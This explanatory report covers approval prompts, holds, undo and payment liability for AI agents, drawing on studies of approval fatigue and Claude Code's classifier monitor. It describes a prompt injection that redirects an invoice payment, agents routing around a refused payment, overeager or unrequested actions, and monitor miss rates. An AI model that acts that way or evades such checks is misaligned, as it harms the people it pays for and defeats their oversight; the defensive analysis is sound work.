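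Many small firms have no written policy, but the tests of *Trident* suggest that a builder can give them a useful default. The tests included a generic policy that allowed all reading and required either a task permission or the user's approval for every change. Under this policy, GPT-4.1 finished 52.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 54.2% under the administrator's detailed policy. Successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8% if the user approved everything. The detailed policy was better mainly because it denied some dangerous calls outright, so a hurried employee could not approve them.

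## Approval by a person

When a runtime check returns "ask" for the $4,800 payment, the software holds the tool call and shows it to the employee, who allows or refuses it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds the same pattern on the major agent platforms. The agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. The employee needs enough information about the transfer to decide whether to refuse it.

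### What the employee needs to see

"The assistant wants to use send_payment. Allow?" gives the employee nothing to judge. A useful request would look more like this:

| Item | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's account | Ends in 7731, never paid before | Printed on the emailed invoice |
| Last account paid for this supplier | Ends in 2046 | The firm's payment records |
| Amount | $4,800 | Printed on the emailed invoice |
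| Can the firm undo it? | No, not without the recipient's or bank's help | The bank's transfer rules |

The third column matters because it shows the employee that an email is the only source for the new account number. The approval request for the message to customers should include the full text, the number of recipients and the old price next to the new one.

Ordinary code should fill in these fields from the tool call and the firm's records. If the model writes the summary, an invoice that misled it about the payment can also make the summary wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, in which a reviewer sees a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

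Coding agents often tell users too little when asking for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and 31 involved approval requests that showed commands instead of their effects on files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, proposes that requests also show whether the user could recover from the action.

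TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes a ChatGPT approval prompt that showed the exact email only if the writer clicked "Details" before clicking "Allow". This works for a careful reviewer, but a hurried user can approve the email without reading it. For irreversible actions, the exact content should be visible without an extra click.

Even a complete request may not be enough if everything in it comes from the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Here, the employee can phone the supplier at a number from the firm's own records, because the number on the invoice might be the fraudster's.

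### Executing exactly what the person approved

Once the employee clicks "Allow", the builder's software should execute the stored call. If it has the model write the call again, the new call may contain a different account or amount. An approval should cover only one attempt, as in NOMOS, and should expire soon.

When a call's inputs refer to something that can change, the software should store the contents as well as the call. Suppose the employee approves an email that uses a saved template and goes to a list called "all customers". The software should save the actual text and addresses at the moment of approval. Otherwise, someone could edit the template or the list before the email goes out, and the software would send a version nobody approved. Scripts have the same problem, because an agent could edit `setup.py` after the user has approved running it.

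A person may want to correct a request instead of refusing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one mode for simple confirmation and another that lets the person change the inputs or add information before execution.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents, by design, look for alternatives after a user denies a request. An agent that is refused one $4,800 transfer might try two of $2,400, or use a different payment tool. Recording the refusal against the recipient's account and having every payment tool check that record helps prevent this.

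### How well people review requests

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people much like the firm's employee, none of whom worked in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The approval requests described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

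The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

Some approvals were reasonable. Thirty people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. The group blocked about two-thirds of the other actions. However, the participants were looking at a simulation, with no money or files of their own at stake.

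A second group of 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions they were asked about but had not requested, compared with 40% in the first group. Yan recruited some of the second group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one. But it does not support the idea that people who write their own rules review the remaining approval requests more carefully.

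People can catch far fewer dangerous actions when approval requests are technical and numerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell as the session went on.

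This decline is called approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, since most requests are safe, and it doesn't prove trust either. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat it as permission to stop asking.

Many users turn off permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 reports partly to automatic approval, which users had often turned on so they wouldn't have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

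### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones, about the rate in Yan's first group. Out of 10,000 requests, 20 are harmful. The reviewer catches 12 and approves 8. If the reviewer refuses no harmless requests, they approve 9,988 requests in total, or about 832 for every harmful one they catch. Roughly one in 1,250 approved requests is harmful.

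The results are much worse at the rates Anthropic measured:

| Share of harmful requests caught | Harms caught | Harms let through | Requests reviewed per harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 833 |
| 13.6% | 2.7 | 17.3 | 3,676 |
| 5% | 1 | 19 | 10,000 |

If reviewing each request takes $2 of the employee's time and each harm would cost $4,800, review saves money in the first row, where catching one harm costs about $1,670. In the second row, catching one harm costs about $7,350, which is more than the loss it prevents.

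The 60% rate is probably too generous for this example. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were unrequested, so participants regularly had something to refuse. A reviewer who sees 499 harmless requests for each harmful one has much less reason to keep checking.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's response to approval fatigue was to have a second model, instead of the user, review the actions that could do real damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design:

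1. Tools that only read, and edits to files inside the user's project, go ahead without review.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow them.
3. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning.
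4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. A persuasive argument from the agent or an instruction planted in a web page therefore never reaches the classifier.

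Anthropic measured both kinds of error when it introduced the mode:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for example by using a credential it happened to find. The second stage nearly eliminates needless blocks but lets more overeager actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

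In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's shared history. Similarly, a request to pay a supplier's invoice doesn't authorize payment to a new account. The classifier has no access to the invoice or the firm's payment records, so it couldn't determine where the account number came from. A gate that compares account numbers would be more useful there.

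Auto mode still did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

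Anthropic sells the product and ran or commissioned these tests, but it published results that limit the claim. It calls the 17% "the honest number" and says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. It made the mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. OpenAI offers a similar automatic reviewer and warns that it can make mistakes.

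### The email to the FBI

On September 20, 2026, the podcaster Katie Miller shared screenshots on X from a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from a connected Gmail account without being asked. The post drew more than 8.2 million views. The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT admitting that it sent the email, but no independent evidence confirms this, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026).

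Miller had reportedly held up to $1 million of stock in xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and denied being paid for her posts, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months*. Her financial interest is a reason for caution about how the story spread, but it has little bearing on whether the Reddit user's account is true.

ChatGPT's apparent admission is weak evidence, because a model can describe an action that never happened. The reported promise of "no more" unauthorized actions is just as weak, because a chat message doesn't change the account's permissions. OpenAI doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the case.

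OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email among the actions that may need additional review. Which confirmation should have appeared depends on the user's setting:

| Setting | Before sending an email |
|---|---|
| Always ask | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow read actions | ChatGPT asks |
| Allow low-risk actions | ChatGPT may ask or refuse if it rates the email as higher-risk |
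| Allow all actions | ChatGPT can send it without asking |

OpenAI may have changed these settings since September. If they applied then, and ChatGPT sent the email without asking under either of the first two, OpenAI's safeguard would have failed. Under the last, the user would have turned confirmation off, perhaps without expecting anything like an email to the FBI. The user may also have approved a request without reading it, or ChatGPT may have sent nothing. Gmail's Sent folder, the permission setting and OpenAI's record of the tool call could help show which explanation is right, but none of them appears to be public.

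Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, recounts reports involving two named users of Instinct, a personal assistant. The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton said it had sent an innocuous email without consulting her. Another investor, Jason Yeh, asked it to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel, who heads the AI governance organization EqualAI, argues that permission to read an inbox shouldn't automatically include permission to send from it. By the same reasoning, permission to search for reservations shouldn't automatically include permission to book one, and the assistant should show the cancellation fee before the user confirms.

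### Real control or misplaced blame

Approval can give the employee real control, because the employee knows the supplier, can phone to check, and can stop the payment before the money leaves. Burgess's principle is that whoever is free to refuse something is responsible for accepting it. This fits an employee who approves a payment much better than one who never sees it. Products such as ChatGPT Wallet, which asks the user to approve each purchase, rely on the same idea.

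The opposing view is that approval often shifts blame to a person who has little control over what happens. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation and its maker.

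*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a user who is trying to get a job done while also judging whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate, and what might follow from it. Few people can do all of that for every approval request, and the maker of the agent knows far more than the user about how the agent fails.

Responsibility therefore depends on the request. If the employee saw that the account was new, had time to phone the supplier and clicked "Allow" anyway, the employee fairly bears part of the responsibility. If the request named only a tool and was the fifty-first of the day, most of the responsibility belongs to the builder, who can foresee from Anthropic's experiment that people miss dangers in a long series of requests. Adding a prompt that names only a tool to satisfy a legal duty of human oversight wouldn't give the employee any more control.

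The usual reply is to ask a person to approve only rare, consequential actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and uses a model in which reviewers tire to show that sending them more actions can make a system less safe. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible. If that rate held for an agent making 500 calls a day, a person would need to approve about four of them.

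Asking people to approve fewer requests prevents more harm only if they review each one more carefully. Suppose software selects 200 of 10,000 requests for review, including 18 of the 20 harmful ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of the harmful requests they see would stop about 11, compared with 12 if they reviewed everything, but would review 98% fewer requests. To stop more than 12, the reviewer must catch more than two-thirds of the 18. At 90%, the reviewer would stop about 16, and 4 would get through, including the 2 that the software missed.

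Some evidence suggests that people can be more attentive. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans because they dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but they are evidently reading them. But in Yan's third group, a model screened the 18 actions and passed on only ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who reviewed everything. Ten requests within a few minutes is still a lot, though, and neither Yan nor Anthropic tested people who receive only a few in a day.

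The small firm could ask for approval only before mass emails and payments to unfamiliar accounts. With 20 such payments a year, the employee would get a payment request about every two and a half weeks and would have plenty of time to phone the supplier.

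## Delaying and undoing actions

Unlike an approval request, which stops an action until the employee says yes, a hold lets the action go ahead after a set time unless someone cancels it. For the customer email, the builder's software would put the message in an outbox and pass it to the email host ten minutes later. Until then, the firm can easily cancel it.

### "Undo send" is a short delay

Gmail users can choose to have 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds to cancel a message after sending it, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, they have no other way to recall it, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Microsoft allows up to 10 seconds in the new Outlook and on the web. In classic Outlook for Windows, Microsoft explains, users can set a rule that holds all outgoing messages in the Outbox for up to 120 minutes, with any exceptions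 they choose.

These features suit a person who spots a mistake just after clicking "Send". When an agent sends the email, there may be nobody looking at the screen where the "Undo" button appears. A rule in the employee's copy of Outlook probably won't affect email that the assistant sends through other software. For an agent, the hold works better in the builder's code, which receives every call to the email tool.

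### Why nobody can take back a delivered email

Mail servers pass messages to each other using SMTP, a standard that Klensin (2008) describes in *RFC 5321*. When the customer's server replies "250 OK" after receiving the text, it accepts responsibility for delivering the message or passing it on. The message is then on a computer that neither the firm nor its email host controls, and SMTP has no command for taking it back.

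Recall features work only if the recipient's system supports them. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) describes one for its business email service. The sender's Outlook generates a recall message. Microsoft's servers intercept this message and permanently delete the original email from the recipient's mailbox, even if the recipient has read that email. Microsoft's own staff had used the feature for months, and the company reported an average success rate above 90%, compared with 40% for the older version. The feature does not delete copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand.

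In 2023, message recall in Exchange Online worked only within one organization. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that it would extend to other organizations starting in mid-August 2026. Cross-tenant recall is off by default and works only if the receiving organization has put the sender's organization on a list. The Exchange team, quoted in Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust*, explained that the receiving organization should decide who can remove messages from its users' mailboxes. Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* adds that messages delivered outside Microsoft 365 cannot be recalled.

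Email recall is almost no use to the small firm, because it works only for customers who use Microsoft 365 and had approved the firm before the mistake.

### The customer email with a ten-minute hold

Suppose the firm has 400 customers, the new price is $120, and the assistant writes $12. At 2:00 the assistant calls the email tool. The builder's software saves the text and the addresses, and notifies the employee and the sales manager. At 2:04 the manager sees "$12" next to last month's $115 and cancels the email before any customer receives it.

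That depends on the notice reaching someone who knows the price and is at work. The customers would notice soonest, but they can't help because they haven't received the email yet. If both people are in a meeting until 2:30, the email goes out unchanged at 2:10 instead of 2:00.

The hold saves an average of *p* × *q* × *L* per mass email, where *p* is the chance that the email is wrong, *q* is the chance that someone cancels a wrong one in time, and *L* is the loss it would cause. If one mass email in 50 is wrong, each wrong one costs $2,000, and someone cancels half of those in time, the hold saves $20 per mass email. A longer hold increases *q*, and an hour would outlast most meetings. If nobody receives a notice, *q* is close to zero and the hold does little more than delay the email.

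The builder could also release the email in batches. If 20 customers receive it first and one of them calls to ask about the price, the firm can cancel the other 380 messages.

Without a hold, or if nobody notices the mistake in time, the firm can send a correction. This helps customers who read it before they act on the first email. It doesn't help with customers who have already ordered at $12 or told other people about the offer, and some will read only the first email. If the assistant had written $1,200 instead, some customers might already have bought from a competitor. A correction would do even less good if the email had revealed one customer's private details to the other 399.

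### GoEX: act first, check afterward

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, made an early case for giving agents an undo function. It argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the proposed code beforehand. The software it described would therefore let the agent act and then let the user reverse the result.

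For requests to online services, GoEX looks up the reverse of each action in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model proposes one, and the software records whether it worked. GoEX's stated philosophy is to let the model "be wrong at most once". That is a poor rule for permanent deletion, where a single mistake loses the data. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to actions with a known reverse.

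GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The model can write a reverse operation, which lets other users keep working but may not reverse the change correctly. Alternatively, the software can leave the database transaction open until the user accepts the change, which guarantees that the database can return to its earlier state but slows the system down.

Patil and colleagues' running example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, a mistake that undo doesn't fix. They fall back on "damage confinement", such as allowing the agent to read email but not send it. They describe a design but don't measure how often undo succeeds.

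Undo is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing external effects such as payments or deletions is rarer still.

### Staging a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of the outbox to everything an agent does in one task. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, which looks to the agent like the real files. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. When the agent finishes, the software checks all of it together, then either applies the file changes and releases everything in the outbox, or discards it all.

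Checking a whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message for the staff on call. Each step is routine, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon records that the message came from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the summary reworded the logs.

In 45 test tasks, an agent without protection completed the harmful action every time. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14 of these actions before they took effect, and Cordon stopped all 45. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around harms that emerge over several steps, which favors Cordon, so the result doesn't show how often it would stop harmful actions in ordinary work.

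When approvals were granted, the average task took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55, about 23% longer. That time includes the wait for approval, so the approvals must have come within seconds, and a busy employee would take longer to respond. Success on two sets of ordinary tasks stayed about the same.

Cordon covers only actions that pass through it, and it can't reverse a message after releasing it. If the software crashes while sending a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves the case for a person to sort out.

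### Snapshots and the work done since

A snapshot is a saved copy of files or data from before the agent changed them. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete or overwrite the snapshot. At PocketOS, a single request deleted both the live database and Railway's ordinary backups. The firm also has to keep each snapshot for longer than it will likely take to notice a mistake. If it takes snapshots nightly, restoring one can erase up to a day of work.

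In 15 trials where an agent had damaged files, Cordon restored them in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences because it ignores files it hasn't been told to track, and none of the 15 tasks could continue. When a cleanup command was added, 12 of the 15 could continue. Cordon is fast because it does work in advance. Preparing and tracking the changes took 22% to 23% of the running time in the 45 test tasks, not counting waits for approval.

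Restoring a saved copy can destroy data even when the restoration works perfectly. Suppose the assistant damages the firm's price list at 2:00, an employee adds a new product at 3:00, and someone restores the 1:59 copy at 4:00. This removes both the damage and the new product. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four versions of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's change and kept the later edit if the two were in different paragraphs. If both edits were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

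Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how many approval requests saved copies could replace. In recordings of 1,209 agent runs without an attack, their check would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and saved copies would have eliminated only one of those requests. Saved copies would have eliminated 14 more in runs with an attack, where a request might have been useful. The estimate covers only additions to private files, but it suggests that saved copies are better as an additional safeguard than as a reason to stop asking for approval.

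### Compensating steps

A database transaction either happens completely or not at all. That is hard to arrange when a task involves several companies, because each would have to lock its records until the others had finished. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which *SagaLLM* (2025) adapts for agents. A saga divides a long task into small transactions T₁, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating step C₁, …, Cₙ. If T₃ fails, the software runs C₂ and then C₁.

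For the firm's price change, the pairs might be:

| Step | Compensating step | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Change the price in the web shop | Restore the old price | Orders at the wrong price |
| Create a discount code | Disable the code | Discounts that customers have used |
| Email all customers | Send a correction | Whatever customers have learned or done |

The software should send the email last, so that if creating the discount code fails, it can restore the shop's price before any customer has heard of the change. *Atomix* (2026) makes a similar point about a task that includes booking a flight and sending an email. If the booking fails after the email has gone, compensating can't recall the email. Its software therefore runs a tool and makes the effect final at separate times.

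Who writes the compensating steps also matters. According to *POLAR*, SagaLLM has a language model write them when it plans the task, while another system, STRATUS, keeps a list of executed actions that a dedicated "undo agent" can reverse. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for also relying on a model to find the inputs for these steps. A model that has just made one mistake could make another and disable the wrong discount code. Ordinary software can avoid this by saving the discount code's identifier when the shop creates it.

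Compensation is also risky when it is unclear whether the original action took place. If the email host's reply never arrives, the 400 emails may or may not have gone out. A correction would confuse customers who never received the first message. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points out that the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to find out, such as a page that reports the status of each request or a safe way to repeat the request.

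### Effects that spread and tasks that can't wait

Once other people act on an email, the firm's software can't undo the consequences. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* uses the term "phantom compensation" for cases where software compensates for an effect but something outside the system that depends on that effect remains. A reseller might have printed the $12 price in a catalog before the correction arrived. If the reseller also uses an agent, the agent might have posted the price in an online shop within seconds, and customers might have ordered there. The firm's record would show a completed correction while the wrong price was still spreading.

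A hold prevents such chains from starting, but some tasks can't wait. A warning to customers about a dangerous product should go out immediately. In Cordon's outage example, holding the message to on-call staff until the agent finishes its task would delay the repair. An agent that needs an answer before it can continue would also get stuck, because nobody can reply to a message that is still in the outbox. The builder could exempt short messages to the firm's own staff and hold mass emails, for which a ten-minute delay rarely matters.

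### Who can add each measure

| Party | What it can add |
|---|---|
| Application builder | An outbox, staging, and a compensating step for each tool |
| Operator | The length of the hold, the people who receive the notice, and backups under a separate login |
| User | Cancellation during the hold |
| Service provider | Delayed deletion, saved versions, and status reports |
| Recipient's organization | Permission for outside senders to recall messages |

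The model developer is left out because none of these measures depends on the model. The builder can add an outbox without anyone's help, so the builder is the obvious party to hold back a mass email. For actions inside another company's system, the builder can use only the delay and undo features that company offers.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) therefore argues that service providers should redesign their systems for agents. Each request would carry an identifier for the agent's task, the provider would pass it on to any other services involved, and one command would reverse everything done for that task. Patil and colleagues had suggested a similar identifier in 2024. Providers would need a reason to pay for this, and keeping changes provisional also has costs. A hotel that reserves a room for an agent's unfinished task can't sell it to anyone else, and *Tracking State Footprints*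 leaves open how long the system should hold the room before automatically cancelling the reservation.

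## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

If the $4,800 has reached the fraudster and nobody can get it back, the firm, a bank or one of the companies behind the assistant has to absorb the loss. Payment law mostly decides which one by asking whether the account holder authorized the payment. When an agent is involved, the answer depends on what went wrong:

- A thief steals the bank login that the firm gave its assistant and sends the money without the assistant's involvement.
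- A fraudster deceives the assistant, as with the altered invoice, and the assistant sends the money using access it legitimately has.
- Nobody commits fraud, but the assistant misreads the user's wishes, for example by booking a nonrefundable flight for the wrong weekend.

### Reversing a payment

A payment is final once the payer can no longer cancel it. How soon that happens depends on the payment system:

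| Payment | Who can reverse it | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, through a dispute called a chargeback | Usually at least 60 days after the statement that shows the charge |
| ACH transfer, the standard US bank transfer | The sender's bank, for a duplicate or a wrong amount or recipient | Five banking days, and only if the money is still there |
| Wire transfer | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | No fixed limit, but rarely after the recipient has withdrawn the money |
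| Instant payment | Nobody on the sender's side, though the recipient's bank may return the money on request | Final within seconds |
| Stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a steady value | Only the recipient, though some issuers can freeze their tokens | Final once the network confirms it, usually within minutes |

The payment system handles a transfer the same way whether a thief, a deceived agent or a careless agent sent it. But the customer doesn't necessarily bear the loss when an instant payment is final, because the bank may owe them a refund even if it can't recover the money.

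Cards offer the most protection. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the card networks voluntarily go further than federal law requires, so cardholders owe nothing for unauthorized transactions and have extra chargeback rights. Merchants pay for this through the fee on each card payment.

A chargeback can help even when the agent had permission to buy. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* describes how fraudsters copied the website of the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley after it closed in 2026, and how ChatGPT included some of the copies in answers to shoppers. If an agent bought shoes from one of these sites and nothing arrived, the cardholder could dispute the charge because the seller never delivered. A US credit card holder has that right by law, while a debit card holder depends mostly on the card network's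 rules. But if the agent ordered the wrong shoes from a real shop, the shop can show that it delivered what the agent ordered, and the buyer depends on the shop's returns policy.

Stablecoin payments may have none of these protections. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks and so has an interest in the matter, warns that agents looking for lower prices may route payments over new systems that lack them. Suppose an agent saves the user 2%, or $10, on a $500 purchase by paying in stablecoins, but the user gives up the chance to dispute the charge. The user loses money on average if more than one in 50 such purchases would have ended in a full chargeback, and may not know that the agent chose stablecoins. A builder can prevent this by limiting the permitted payment methods in the tool schema.

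### Personal accounts under Regulation E

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect people who pay from personal accounts by debit card, ACH or instant payment. They don't protect businesses.

Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized transfers. Under its definition, whose wording is unchanged from the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), someone other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer "without actual authority", and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. The current regulation, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), defines an access device as a card, code or other means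 of access to the account.

SHAZAM's *Reg E and Unauthorized EFT Claims* illustrates the exception with a consumer who gives a friend a debit card to buy a missing ingredient for dinner. If the friend also buys a few personal items without permission, the bank doesn't have to refund those purchases, and the consumer has to recover the money from the friend.

An agent with the consumer's banking password is in much the same position as the friend with the card. The official commentary on the regulation, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, counts PINs and telephone transfer codes as access devices, so an online password very likely qualifies too. The commentary also makes the consumer fully liable when someone they gave the device to exceeds the authority they granted. On that reading, a consumer whose agent paid a fraudster would bear the loss, because the agent used access the consumer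 gave it. A consumer whose agent booked the wrong flight has an even weaker case for a refund, since the ticket is of some benefit to them.

The case is different if a thief steals the password from the agent's provider, because the consumer gave the password to the provider and not to the thief. When a thief uses a lost or stolen access device, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss or theft is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit is generally $500. If $4,800 is stolen, the bank would bear at least $4,750 if the consumer reports within two business days, and generally at least $4,300 if the consumer reports later. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can be liable for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented.

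The comparison with the friend has a weak point. Regulation E refers to a "person", which includes a company but not a piece of software. There are at least three ways to apply it to an agent:

- The agent is the consumer's own tool, like a scheduled bill payment, so the consumer initiated the transfer and it can't be unauthorized.
- The company that provides the agent is the person who received the password, so the exception applies until the consumer notifies the bank.
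- The consumer never gave anyone the password. The agent ran on the consumer's own computer and found it in a file, much as PocketOS's agent found its token. The exception then seems not to apply, but it's unclear whether any "person other than the consumer" made the transfer.

The Consumer Bankers Association says consumers may be liable under these rules for their agents' potentially costly mistakes, while Lande (2026), writing on the website of the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns that AI tools could dramatically increase banks' liability. The text of the rules better supports the association's view when a consumer has knowingly handed over a password, and Lande's when hackers have stolen it from the agent's provider. A consumer who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank as well as change the password, because only the notice ends the exception.

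Some agent providers might have to make refunds themselves. A legal brief by OBA (2022) describes CFPB guidance on apps for sending money to other people. Section 1005.14 of Regulation E covers an app provider that doesn't hold the consumer's account, issues its own means of access, such as a login for the app, and has no agreement with the bank about the transfers. It has most of the duties the bank would otherwise have, including refunding unauthorized transfers. A payment agent's provider might fit this description if it issues its own login, but probably not if the agent types the customer's existing password into the bank's website, because the bank issued that password.

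### Business accounts under Article 4A

The small firm can't rely on Regulation E because it pays from a business account. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, covers wires and most other transfers that businesses send. It would apply to the $4,800 roughly as follows:

1. A payment order is authorized if the firm approved it or is bound by it under the ordinary law of agency. The firm gave the assistant its login and the employee asked it to pay the invoice, so the bank has a strong argument that the order was authorized. The firm then bears the loss.
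2. If a thief sent the order, the firm may still bear the loss. This happens if the firm and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a password and a code, and the bank followed it in good faith.
3. The firm can shift that loss back to the bank by proving that the thief wasn't someone it had entrusted with its payments, and didn't get in through its equipment or a source it controlled.

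A firm with an AI assistant would struggle with the proof in step 3. If the thief took the login from the builder's servers, the bank could argue that the firm had entrusted the builder with its payments. A firm that never shares its login would have an easier case.

Article 4A gives a customer deceived by a fraudster no right to a refund, even if the invoice carried the real supplier's name. The recipient's bank may generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the number belongs to someone other than the named supplier. A firm that does have a claim against its bank must object within a year of receiving notice of the payment.

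### Two routes to a refund in the UK

The think tank RUSI describes a hypothetical case similar to the small firm's. A very small business has an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The owner hasn't clicked on anything or approved the payment.

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, banks must promptly refund payments to which the payer didn't consent. A payer can consent in advance, without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the owner consented by setting up the agent. The owner can reply that permission to settle invoices doesn't cover payments to an account that a fraudster has slipped into one. RUSI points out that authority to pay existing suppliers using verified bank details is narrower than authority to choose whom to pay, and that the rules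 don't specify which a customer grants when setting up an agent.

The other route covers authorized push payment fraud, in which someone tricks the payer into sending the money. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses for such fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies normally split the cost equally, which gives the receiving company a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers. But the rules define a scam as dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", so they may not cover this case, in which the fraudster manipulated software.

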